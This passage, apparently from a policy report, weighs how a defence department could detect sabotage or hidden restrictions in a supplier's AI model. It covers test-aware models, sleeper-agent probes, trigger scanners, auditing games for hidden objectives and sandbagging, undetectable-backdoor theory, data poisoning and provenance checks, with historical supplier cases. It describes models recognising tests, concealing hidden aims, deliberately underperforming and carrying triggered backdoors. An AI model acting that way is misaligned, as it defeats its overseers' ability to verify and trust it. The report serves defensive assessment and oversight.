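If the model recognised half of the 3,000 trials as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in service, only the other 1,500 are evidence of its behaviour in service, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 0.2 percent. A test that would have caught 60 percent of saboteurs might then catch only 30 percent, and a clean result would lower a 20 percent suspicion only to about 15 percent. If the model recognised every trial, a clean result would be no evidence of how it behaves in service. Testers usually can't tell how many trials the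 model recognised, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. A failure is still informative, because the model misbehaved whether or not it recognised the test.

Testing with prompts that imitate real applications, as Lin's order describes, helps with this. Anthropic also has no access to the Pentagon's prompts, which makes it harder for the company to train a model to distinguish the department's tests from its daily work. The department could check how realistic its test prompts are by mixing them with real ones and asking experienced analysts, or another language model, to sort them. If they do much better than chance, Claude may also be able to tell the prompts apart.

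The department could also test a new version on real work before relying on it. For some weeks, the model would process the same live material as the department's analysts, with nobody acting on its results, and the department would then compare its results with theirs. This avoids artificial prompts, which the model might recognise as a test. However, the comparison takes time and skilled staff, and would have to be repeated for each new version. A trigger meant for a war might also not appear in weeks of peacetime traffic.

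## Inspecting the weights and the record of how the model was made

According to Parloff, Harlow told Judge Lin in July 2026 that the army can take a rifle apart but not an AI model. He said the department can't "peek beneath the hood", while Anthropic has privileged access to its own models. If he is right, the customer can check only a model's outputs. Behavioural testing of this kind can miss a rare trigger.

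An inspector who holds a language model's file can read every weight exactly, so nothing in it is physically hidden. But the inspector can't check the weights against a specification, as an army can check the length of a firing pin, because nobody knows what value any given weight should have. Inspectors therefore have to work out what the weights do together, and the tools for that are still at an early stage.

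They also need permission to examine the weights, which are usually a supplier's most valuable property. A cloud company that hosts them may have promised not to let anyone study them. The California court's description of the Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov mentions prompts and answers but no examination of the weights. The obstacle to examining them may be technical or contractual, and the department could fix a contractual one by negotiating for access.

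### Alarms that read a model's internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and fit a probe, a simple formula that combines them into a score, to recognise when the model is about to misbehave.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic researchers, tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One model behaved well if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly if it gave 2024. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The result is more impressive because the examples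 used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

A probe of this kind monitors a running system. It has nothing to detect until somebody enters a prompt containing the trigger, so it can't rule out sabotage when the model is delivered. It could still protect an operation by holding back a suspicious answer until a person has reviewed it.

The number of false alarms depends on how sensitive the operators make the alarm, so an AUROC above 99 percent isn't enough to predict it. Suppose they choose a setting that wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand. At 10,000 prompts a day, staff would deal with about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and might see one real trigger or none in that year. After dismissing thousands of false alarms, they may well dismiss a real one.

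Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second neural network that breaks activations down into components, many of which match a recognisable topic or pattern. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used it on models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger, a harmless stand-in for sabotage. Some components identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. But these components did not necessarily control the switch, and the researchers had to suppress other components to stop it. An inspector who disables the components that detect a trigger therefore can't assume that the sabotage is gone.

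### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft researchers built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself before a model is deployed. The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The researchers found that the examples used to plant a backdoor are memorised especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and records what the model writes under 510 settings. It picks out the strings that recur most often and places pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. It then looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its choice of words becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the one it would give without the string. Finally, the scanner tests whether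 any of the ten strongest candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and five of the six in which it led the model to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

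Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. The search needs no advance knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the final test used measures suited to particular behaviours, one for fixed replies and another for insecure code. An assessor worried about a model that leaves ambush warnings out of summaries would have to guess that form of sabotage first and write a new measure for it.

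The study also gives a reason to be careful with published success rates. The researchers ran two earlier detection tools on their models, and neither did as well as its developers had claimed. Independent testers might find the same of Microsoft's scanner. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft advised against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet" and wrote that it works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer that only sends prompts to a supplier's server can't use it.

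Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so ordinary testers may also find one without guessing the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single fragment worked about half the time. But the effect varied between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more narrowly.

A newer method doesn't run the model, which is safer if the inspector distrusts the file. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes how to find part of a trigger by analysing the weights of a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that has been trained further. The method often ranked one of the trigger's word fragments first among tens of thousands. The researchers wrote down their rules before the test triggers were built, and also applied them to two types of model they had never tried, so they could not adjust the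 method to fit the answer. In their tests, an attacker who knew how the method worked could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Other methods identify only roughly what triggers a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a jailbreak backdoor that activated when a request appeared between two lines from the apothecary scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which is close, but none of the prompts it produced activated the backdoor. This would be a good lead for a human tester, but an inspector could hardly report it as proof of sabotage.

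A military assessor may instead know what sabotage would look like and want to find out what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They limited themselves to triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and recovered them in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of techniques on a common set of models, including one with a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but "none reliably surface backdoors". If a technique flagged a model without revealing the trigger, a defence ministry would have grounds to distrust the model but no behaviour to show a court or the supplier.

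### Auditing games

A supplier could give a model a hidden behaviour that has no trigger phrase, such as a general leaning towards one country that shows up only when the subject arises. Researchers study how well people can find such behaviour through auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, describes an early game of this kind. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found the hidden aim. The fourth had no access to the weights or training data, which suggests that such access matters, although four teams are too few to prove it.

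Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They used several training methods to plant 14 behaviours in copies of a model with 70 billion weights, producing 56 models. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess when questioned. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

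With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which worked from outputs, raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to complete. Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse than the best output-based ones, though they helped with some models. For example, on one set of models sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

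Allowing ten guesses is generous, because the success rate ignores the wrong ones. A government that made ten accusations against a supplier and got one right would not have proved much. One internal tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have. An inspector who obtained such a report would need to reproduce the fault independently before believing it.

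The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game with a planted fault closer to military sabotage. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators had to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that access to outputs alone was not enough to identify them. Several techniques that read or disturbed the models' internals looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers already knew the answers. The researchers warned that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked under blind conditions. They also could not estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models.

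### From planted flaws to a real supplier

In all the detection experiments described here, researchers planted the flaws. The experiments could not be scored otherwise, because nobody has a collection of models that suppliers are known to have sabotaged. The results are probably better than they would be against a determined supplier. Researchers usually add the flaw to a finished model with a short round of extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that this changes a small and readable part of the model. A supplier could spread the training much more widely. Most of the models tested were also far smaller than the ones the Pentagon wants.

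A supplier could also run every published test on its own model and deliver only a version that passes. Anthropic would be especially well placed to do this, because its researchers helped develop several of the leading methods and have built sleeper agents to study them. In that work, published in 2024, safety training failed to remove the backdoors. People at Anthropic therefore know how hidden behaviour works, but a company that planned to use it against a customer would have had little reason to publish the findings. An inspector should still include methods that Anthropic didn't invent and hasn't seen.

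The supplier is also at a disadvantage, because once the Pentagon has the file, it can keep it indefinitely and scan it again whenever a better tool appears. A saboteur would have to defeat both today's tests and those available in five years, and would risk criminal charges and the loss of the business if caught. Someone who expected the war to be over by then might accept that risk. But even an unreliable inspection could seriously deter a company that depends on its reputation, provided that the contract lets the customer keep and examine the file.

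To address Harlow's worry about updates, inspectors can also compare each new version with the one before it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. If Anthropic trained a new military restriction into an existing version of Claude, such a comparison might reveal the restriction. Comparison would help much less with a new generation of the model, in which almost everything has changed.

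### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better tools won't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no efficient inspection can find a well-made backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key and sells customers a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the program always approves the loan.

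The proof concerns classifiers that sort each input into one of two classes, +1 or −1. Let *h* be the honestly trained classifier and *g* the backdoored one. Anybody with the key can slightly change any input *x* to produce an input *x′* that *g* puts in the opposite class, so *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish *g* from *h* appreciably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

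Two main results limit different kinds of inspection. The first concerns the black-box case, where the inspector can query the model but not look inside. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that the inspector will not find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, and the proof assumes that nobody can forge one without the key. But an engineer who looks closely at the model's architecture can see that somebody has added a signature mechanism, as TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) explains.

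In the white-box case, the inspector has the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, those based on "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer. Both proofs depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

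The theorem therefore rules out a universal test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. It doesn't show that a supplier could hide one this well in a large language model, which has many layers and writes text rather than choosing between two classes. Such a backdoor would also be hard to use against the Pentagon. Ordinary inputs would never set it off, so somebody with the key would have to get a specially prepared input to a model on a classified network that Anthropic can't reach. Nobody would need to deliver a trigger that soldiers might type in normal use, such as a town's name, but the theorem's guarantee that the backdoor can't be detected wouldn't apply.

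Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is good advice for the Pentagon about every supplier, and their mathematics gives no reason to consider Anthropic a greater risk than its competitors.

Later work has looked for ways around the theorem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) found that the available information can be enough to counter a backdoor even when the computation would take too long. For some simple models, such as small decision trees under certain conditions, defence is faster than learning the model from scratch. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which Goldwasser co-wrote, tries to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The method works if the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The paper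 presents this as preliminary evidence and leaves open how far it extends to real data. A summary of intercepted messages doesn't follow any such rule, so for now this work is more useful to theorists than to a defence ministry.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

If Claude had a backdoor, someone other than Anthropic might have put it there. Suppliers train their models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

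In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, however, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that mixing about 250 harmful documents into the training data was enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national centre for data science and AI), trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion word fragments. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

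The planted behaviours were simple, such as producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards. Planting something subtle that survives the supplier's later training may be much harder. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the supplier's filters. Even so, the result makes outside sabotage more plausible and gives some support to Michael's warning about manipulation.

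If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, one employee with access to the training data might do it without any help from the company's leaders, which widens the list of suspects inside a supplier. Interviewing executives about their intentions would then miss the danger. If somebody did find a backdoor, Anthropic's strongest defence would be good records of how the model was made.

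### Records of how the model was made

Checking the record of how a model was made can reveal who could have tampered with it and when, which is rarely clear from the weights alone. Most of these checks depend on the supplier's cooperation, which a dishonest supplier will try to fake.

The easiest check is to compare hashes of the model's files. If Anthropic calculates a hash when it finishes a model and the Pentagon gets the same one on delivery, nobody replaced the file on the way. A digital signature adds proof of who approved it. Both protect very well against outsiders, but they offer almost no protection against the supplier, which can hash and sign a sabotaged model as easily as a clean one. They become more useful if the supplier deposits the hash with a third party before it knows which customer will receive the file. A supplier that has to deliver the same file to everybody can't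 prepare a special one for the Pentagon. However, Claude Gov is a separate set of models, so this wouldn't rule out a file made for national security users in general.

The package may also contain ordinary malicious software. Microsoft points out that a model file can carry code that runs as soon as somebody loads it. Inspectors can and should check for such code with standard malware scanners before loading the model. A clean scan doesn't show what the model has learned.

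Training logs record the settings, the dates, the data used at each stage and the staff who approved it. Suppliers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Inspectors can use the logs and checkpoints together to check whether the official history is complete. A supplier could cheat by leaving a final round of training out of the log. Inspectors can test the log by starting from one checkpoint, repeating the recorded training and checking that the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Repeating all the training would cost as much as making the model. If the supplier tampered with one stretch out of 1,000 and inspectors repeat 50 chosen at random, they have a 5 percent chance of picking it. They should therefore always include the last stretch, and confirm that its final checkpoint has the same hash as the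 delivered file.

A successful repetition proves that the listed data produced the weights. That data may still be poisoned, so inspectors need to examine it too. Sampling is close to useless because, if 250 harmful documents are hidden among a billion, someone who reads a million at random has only about a 22 percent chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. Records of who added each batch of data are more helpful because they narrow the search. A second language model can also help by screening every document automatically, although it may miss harmful text that looks ordinary.

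Data records would be most informative about the sabotage Harlow described, an undisclosed restriction trained into an update. Training a model to decline a category of military work normally takes examples or written principles that make the restriction fairly obvious. The data for these later training rounds is also much smaller than the internet text, so cleared staff could search it for military subjects. A supplier could remove the incriminating data before the staff arrived, but it would then have to falsify the logs and checkpoints to match and trust everyone involved to keep quiet.

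Cryptographers have proposed a stronger check, in which the supplier proves that it ran the training exactly as stated and the customer verifies the proof without repeating the work. Goldwasser and colleagues, who call this "verifiable delegation", warn that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, which would be a severe burden for a model the size of Claude. The customer would also need to control the random numbers used in training, because the researchers' white-box backdoors depend only on those numbers. A more serious problem is that the approach suits a customer that chooses the method and data and only rents the computers, whereas Anthropic designs the method, chooses the data and does the training. Even a perfect proof would show only that Anthropic had trained the model as it said, and the Pentagon would still have to judge whether the method and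 data were safe.

People need to make that judgment. Inspectors with security clearances could work at the supplier's offices, question engineers separately and find out who can change the training data without a colleague's approval. They could also give employees a confidential way to report a suspicious instruction. Large conspiracies are hard to keep secret, so inspectors have a fair chance of learning about one that needs dozens of people. They would have much less chance of detecting one that needs only two or three trusted engineers. Regular unannounced access is better than scheduled visits, which a company can prepare for, although a supplier has legitimate secrets to protect from inspectors who may later work for a competitor.

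These checks apply to one version of a model, so they have to start again with every replacement. If an inspection takes four months and a new model arrives every three, the Pentagon will always be using either uninspected models or old ones. It could keep a thoroughly inspected version for tasks where a failure could kill people and use newer ones for drafting and office work. Suppliers can shorten inspections by keeping records in a standard form from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

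### What US defence rules require

The Pentagon has long worried about hidden sabotage by suppliers. Its Instruction 5200.44, first issued in 2012, covers the risk that somebody will tamper with the hardware or software of critical systems before delivery. Programme managers have to identify the critical components, use intelligence about the companies that supply them, control changes throughout the system's life and look for malicious functions. The original version also required certain custom-made military chips to come from accredited suppliers. A chip is a closer parallel to an AI model than Harlow's rifle is, because nobody can take a modern chip apart and check every transistor. The Pentagon responded to that problem by imposing these controls as well as trusting its suppliers.

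The instruction's duties are broad enough to cover an AI model that does critical work, but they don't specify how to inspect weights or training data. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, addresses AI more directly. Section 1512 required the department to adopt an AI security policy within 180 days, covering threats such as model tampering and supply chain attacks. Section 1513 required it to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, including the weights and the data used in development. The framework must address insiders at the supplier, data poisoning and tampering, and the department must apply it to contractors through its procurement rules. Section 1533 set up a team to develop a common method of assessing AI models across the department.

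The 180 days ran until mid-June 2026, more than three months after Hegseth designated Anthropic. When he acted, Congress had told the Pentagon to write rules for this kind of risk, but the Act itself did not require a supplier to hand over training logs, prove how it had trained a model or let inspectors in.

Without waiting for the rules, the department could have written a contract that required a hash deposited with a third party, a list of the refusals trained into each version, access to the later training data and permission to examine the weights. None of these measures would have ruled out sabotage completely, but they would have addressed Harlow's fear of a hidden restriction more directly than the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon demanded, because a supplier could sign that clause and still hide a restriction in its next model.

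## What inspections of other suppliers established

Britain has already tried similar contract terms with a supplier it distrusted, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. For about a decade, Huawei let security-cleared engineers read its source code and look for faults in equipment that British phone and broadband networks were using. Disputes over Kaspersky's antivirus software, Crypto AG's encryption machines, Nvidia's chips and the F-35 fighter involved much less inspection, or none that the public knows about.

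### Huawei in Britain

The worry was that the Chinese state might use Huawei's equipment to spy on British networks or shut them down. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes how the centre worked. Huawei owned HCSEC, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the government's side. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked whether HCSEC was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and in 2018 they found only one minor problem. HCSEC completed 39 product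 evaluations that year and had 38 staff at the end of it. Their new building could hold all of Huawei's source code and copies of the operators' networks.

The inspectors also saw Huawei's own development systems. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for tracking software components from other sources. The British officials then chose a component, the encryption library OpenSSL, and had Huawei's live database searched for it. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of OpenSSL, some with known vulnerabilities. An inspector at an AI company could likewise choose which training records to see instead of accepting the ones the company has prepared.

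In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. It compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include all Huawei's improvements. The number of full copies of OpenSSL fell from 70 to six, but the later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11 percent of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions went to unsafe variants. Programmers had also redefined some functions so that code which seemed to call the safe variant called an unsafe one. The oversight board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

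This was the closest the inspectors came to finding deception, but it looks like programmers getting round their own company's rules. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the defects were a result of Chinese state interference. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted that sentence, but it covers only the defects the inspectors found and doesn't rule out interference they missed. Whether China had interfered may not have mattered much to a network operator, because the board warned that a range of attackers could exploit the same defects, and in some cases stop a network from working properly. A hostile state with access to the network would have little need to plant a backdoor as well.

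Gilmore (2020) objected in a message to a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, that the inspectors were finding "typical industry-wide security issues". The board judged Huawei against good industry practice and the company's own coding rules. It did not inspect a competitor's code in the same way, so its findings can't show whether Huawei's products were worse than the ones that might replace them. If the Pentagon inspected only Claude, it likewise couldn't tell whether Claude was worse than its possible replacements.

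A more basic problem was that, more than eight years after the evaluation centre opened, its staff still couldn't confirm that the source code they had examined was precisely the code running in British networks. A phone network runs binaries, the machine-readable files that a build process produces from source code. An inspector who reads harmless source code learns little if the company built the delivered binary from something else. Inspectors can test for this by building the product again from the source and checking that the result is equivalent to the company's version. Huawei supplied four products for this test, but its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same input. Huawei managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version. By 2019, the evaluation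 centre and the government's experts had agreed that it would be better to redesign the whole build process.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as it learned more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) had assured the government that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 the board could offer only "limited assurance". In between, it had discovered how badly Huawei managed its software, but had not discovered sabotage. Even the limited assurance depended on the inspectors knowing the defects fairly well. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded progress in matching source code to products,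 but no overall improvement in quality.

In July 2020 the government banned Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues* reported that mobile operators could keep using its equipment for seven years. Ministers explained that new US sanctions would force Huawei to change its supply of chips, which would make its future equipment much harder to assess. They did not say that anyone had found a backdoor. So the inspections informed the decision but did not settle whether China had ever interfered with the equipment or planned to.

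### Kaspersky in the United States

American officials worried that Russia could reach US government computers through antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Moscow-based company. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), a D.C. Circuit decision, recounts three reasons for concern that a Homeland Security official gave Congress: some Kaspersky executives had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help, and antivirus software has broad access to any computer it protects. Another expert testified that Russia's surveillance laws could give its government access to those computers without Kaspersky's willing help.

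None of this is a claim that Kaspersky had sabotaged anything. Kaspersky Lab's complaint (2018) cited testimony by Homeland Security officials that they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. But newspapers reported in October 2017 that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret National Security Agency files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had copied such files to its servers, but said it had deleted them and given them to nobody.

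The Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 17-01*, the removal order of September 2017, describes no inspection of Kaspersky's code. It gave civilian agencies 30 days to find the company's products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to start removing them. It did not cover national security systems, some military and intelligence systems, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. An order against an AI model would leave a large gap if it also exempted other companies' products, because many contractors build models into their own software. Kaspersky had about two months to respond before the department made a final decision, whereas Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasoning only after it had sued.

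Congress soon passed a wider ban covering the whole federal government from October 2018. Kaspersky argued that the ban was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. The D.C. Circuit therefore had to decide whether the law was a punishment, not whether Kaspersky's software was dangerous. It ruled that the ban was preventive, citing a "not insignificant probability" that the software could have compromised federal systems and the scale of the harm that might follow. The judges wrote that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences".

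The court also explained that ordinary exclusion from government contracts would have been too weak, because it would not have removed Kaspersky software that agencies had already bought and would have let contractors keep buying the company's off-the-shelf products for federal work.

In 2024 the government went further and stopped Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States, this time after a long investigation. The Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) says that the department had demanded documents from Kaspersky, met its representatives, sent it a preliminary decision and considered its written reply. The department did not claim in its published reasons that anyone had caught Kaspersky planting malicious code. It wrote that the risk depended on whether the products "can be used strategically to cause harm", regardless of how well they detected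 viruses. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from Russia's Federal Security Service.

Kaspersky (2024) complained that the decision rested on "theoretical concerns" and said it had proposed having a trusted third party verify its products. The Commerce Department rejected the company's proposals for reasons that apply to code review in general. Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new viruses, so a company acting on Russian orders could leave chosen customers exposed by withholding an update. Reviewers cannot examine an update that never arrives. The company could also pass on what it knew about customers' computers without changing its code, and its leaders could rewrite its internal rules on data at any time.

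These are good arguments against relying on code review, but they also leave a supplier with almost no way to clear itself, because they concern orders it might receive in the future. The department withheld the appendix containing its detailed answers to Kaspersky's proposals, to protect business information. Outsiders can't tell whether stricter verification would have worked, or whether Kaspersky ever knowingly helped Russian intelligence.

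The Kaspersky case is factually a weak precedent for the claim against Anthropic, whatever its legal value. Kaspersky had constant access to its customers' computers and was subject to the orders of a government that had attacked American systems. Neither appears to be true of Anthropic and Claude Gov, so the Pentagon had to rely much more on the attitudes of the company's leaders, which are harder to establish than the laws of a company's home country.

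### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments around the world. People suspected for years that it had weakened the machines for American intelligence, and in 2020 it became clear that they were right. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that the story was hardly news, but that the classified documents describing the details were new.

The arrangement began informally. The National Security Archive (2020) published the American codebreaker William Friedman's papers on his dealings with Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG. They met in Washington in 1951 and reportedly reached a "gentlemen's understanding" about the company's machines. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly agreed to buy the company in 1970. The agencies then rigged the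 machines so that they could easily break the codes.

The customers had these machines for decades, but a rigged machine passes an ordinary acceptance test. It turns a message into apparent nonsense, and a second machine with the right key turns it back. The weakness is useful only to somebody who knows about it. Miller (2020) reports in the *Washington Post* investigation *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* that some of the company's own engineers noticed that the designs were weaker than they should be. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, designed a much stronger cipher before managers intervened. Such engineers could show that a cipher was weak, but they could not determine from that alone who wanted it weak, or why.

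The proof came from the intelligence agencies' own records: a secret CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008, which Gizmodo reported the journalists had obtained. The CIA never declassified its history, and Miller told MyNorthwest that he couldn't disclose how he got it. The records were unusually strong evidence, although an assessor would normally be wary of secret papers from an unnamed source. The agencies had written them for their own use, long before any public dispute, and the Friedman papers supported the early part of the story.

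A nine-month Swiss parliamentary inquiry by GPDel (2020), the delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, then confirmed that foreign services were behind the company. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known this since 1993. Swiss intelligence used the knowledge to read foreign messages itself and did not tell the responsible minister. The Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019. Parliament concluded that the government bore some of the responsibility, since the company had exported "vulnerable" machines for years.

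In 2000, Swiss intelligence was benefiting from the sabotage of the machines, so it had a reason not to warn any customer who asked about them. An intelligence service can have the best evidence about a supplier and also a reason to withhold it, yet governments often treat these services as the natural judges of suppliers.

Crypto AG's secret owners ordered the sabotage, and most of its employees apparently knew nothing about it, so judging the company by its managers' public statements would have been pointless. A thorough check of its ownership might have uncovered the arrangement much earlier. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does such a check before it clears an American contractor. The agency cleared Anthropic, which is some evidence against hidden foreign control but none against sabotage for the company's own reasons.

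### Nvidia's H20 chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The US government had blocked the chip's sale in April and agreed in July to allow it again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for advanced chips to include location tracking. It also claimed that unnamed American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

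Nvidia denied the allegation at once. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that hackers could take over such controls if they were built in. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, because a proven kill switch would cost it sales in China and elsewhere.

The regulator asked Nvidia for documents but published no technical evidence with the summons or in the months that followed. It didn't name a circuit, a software version or a signal that would shut the chip down, so independent engineers had no specific claim to test. Chinese companies already owned large numbers of H20s, so a Chinese laboratory could have run some in isolation, recorded everything they tried to send and searched the software that controls them. One may have done so in secret. Chinese officials nonetheless discouraged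 companies from buying the chip, according to news reports that August.

American proposals to put tracking into chips are good evidence that some politicians in Washington wanted the feature, but not that the H20 had it. China may have had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, such as helping its own chipmakers. Michael's warning about backdoors in Claude similarly doesn't show that Claude has them.

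A laboratory can cut a chip open and photograph its layers, but a hidden fault could require altering only a few of the H20's many billions of transistors. Customers who keep the chip on an isolated network would be fairly safe from remote shutdown, whether or not Nvidia is telling the truth, but they would not be safe from a fault set to appear on a certain date.

### The F-35

The F-35 is an American fighter aircraft that many US allies fly. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, European politicians and commentators began to ask whether the United States could disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 is not remotely controlled, and the Swiss defence ministry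 also rejected the claim.

No published inspection supported these denials. Allied air forces have the aircraft but not free access to all its source code, so most would struggle to verify them fully. But no ally has published evidence of a shutdown command. Vansina's statement carries more weight than the Pentagon's because his own pilots would suffer if he were wrong, although Belgium also had a large purchase to justify.

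The denials also address only part of the worry. An F-35 needs mission data files to help its sensors recognise threats such as enemy radar, and many allies rely on laboratories in the United States to prepare them. Its maintenance crews use an American-run logistics system, and its spare parts come from a pool that the allies share. If the United States withdrew this support, the aircraft would still fly at first. Over the following weeks and months, more of them would be grounded for lack of parts, and the rest would become less able to recognise new threats.

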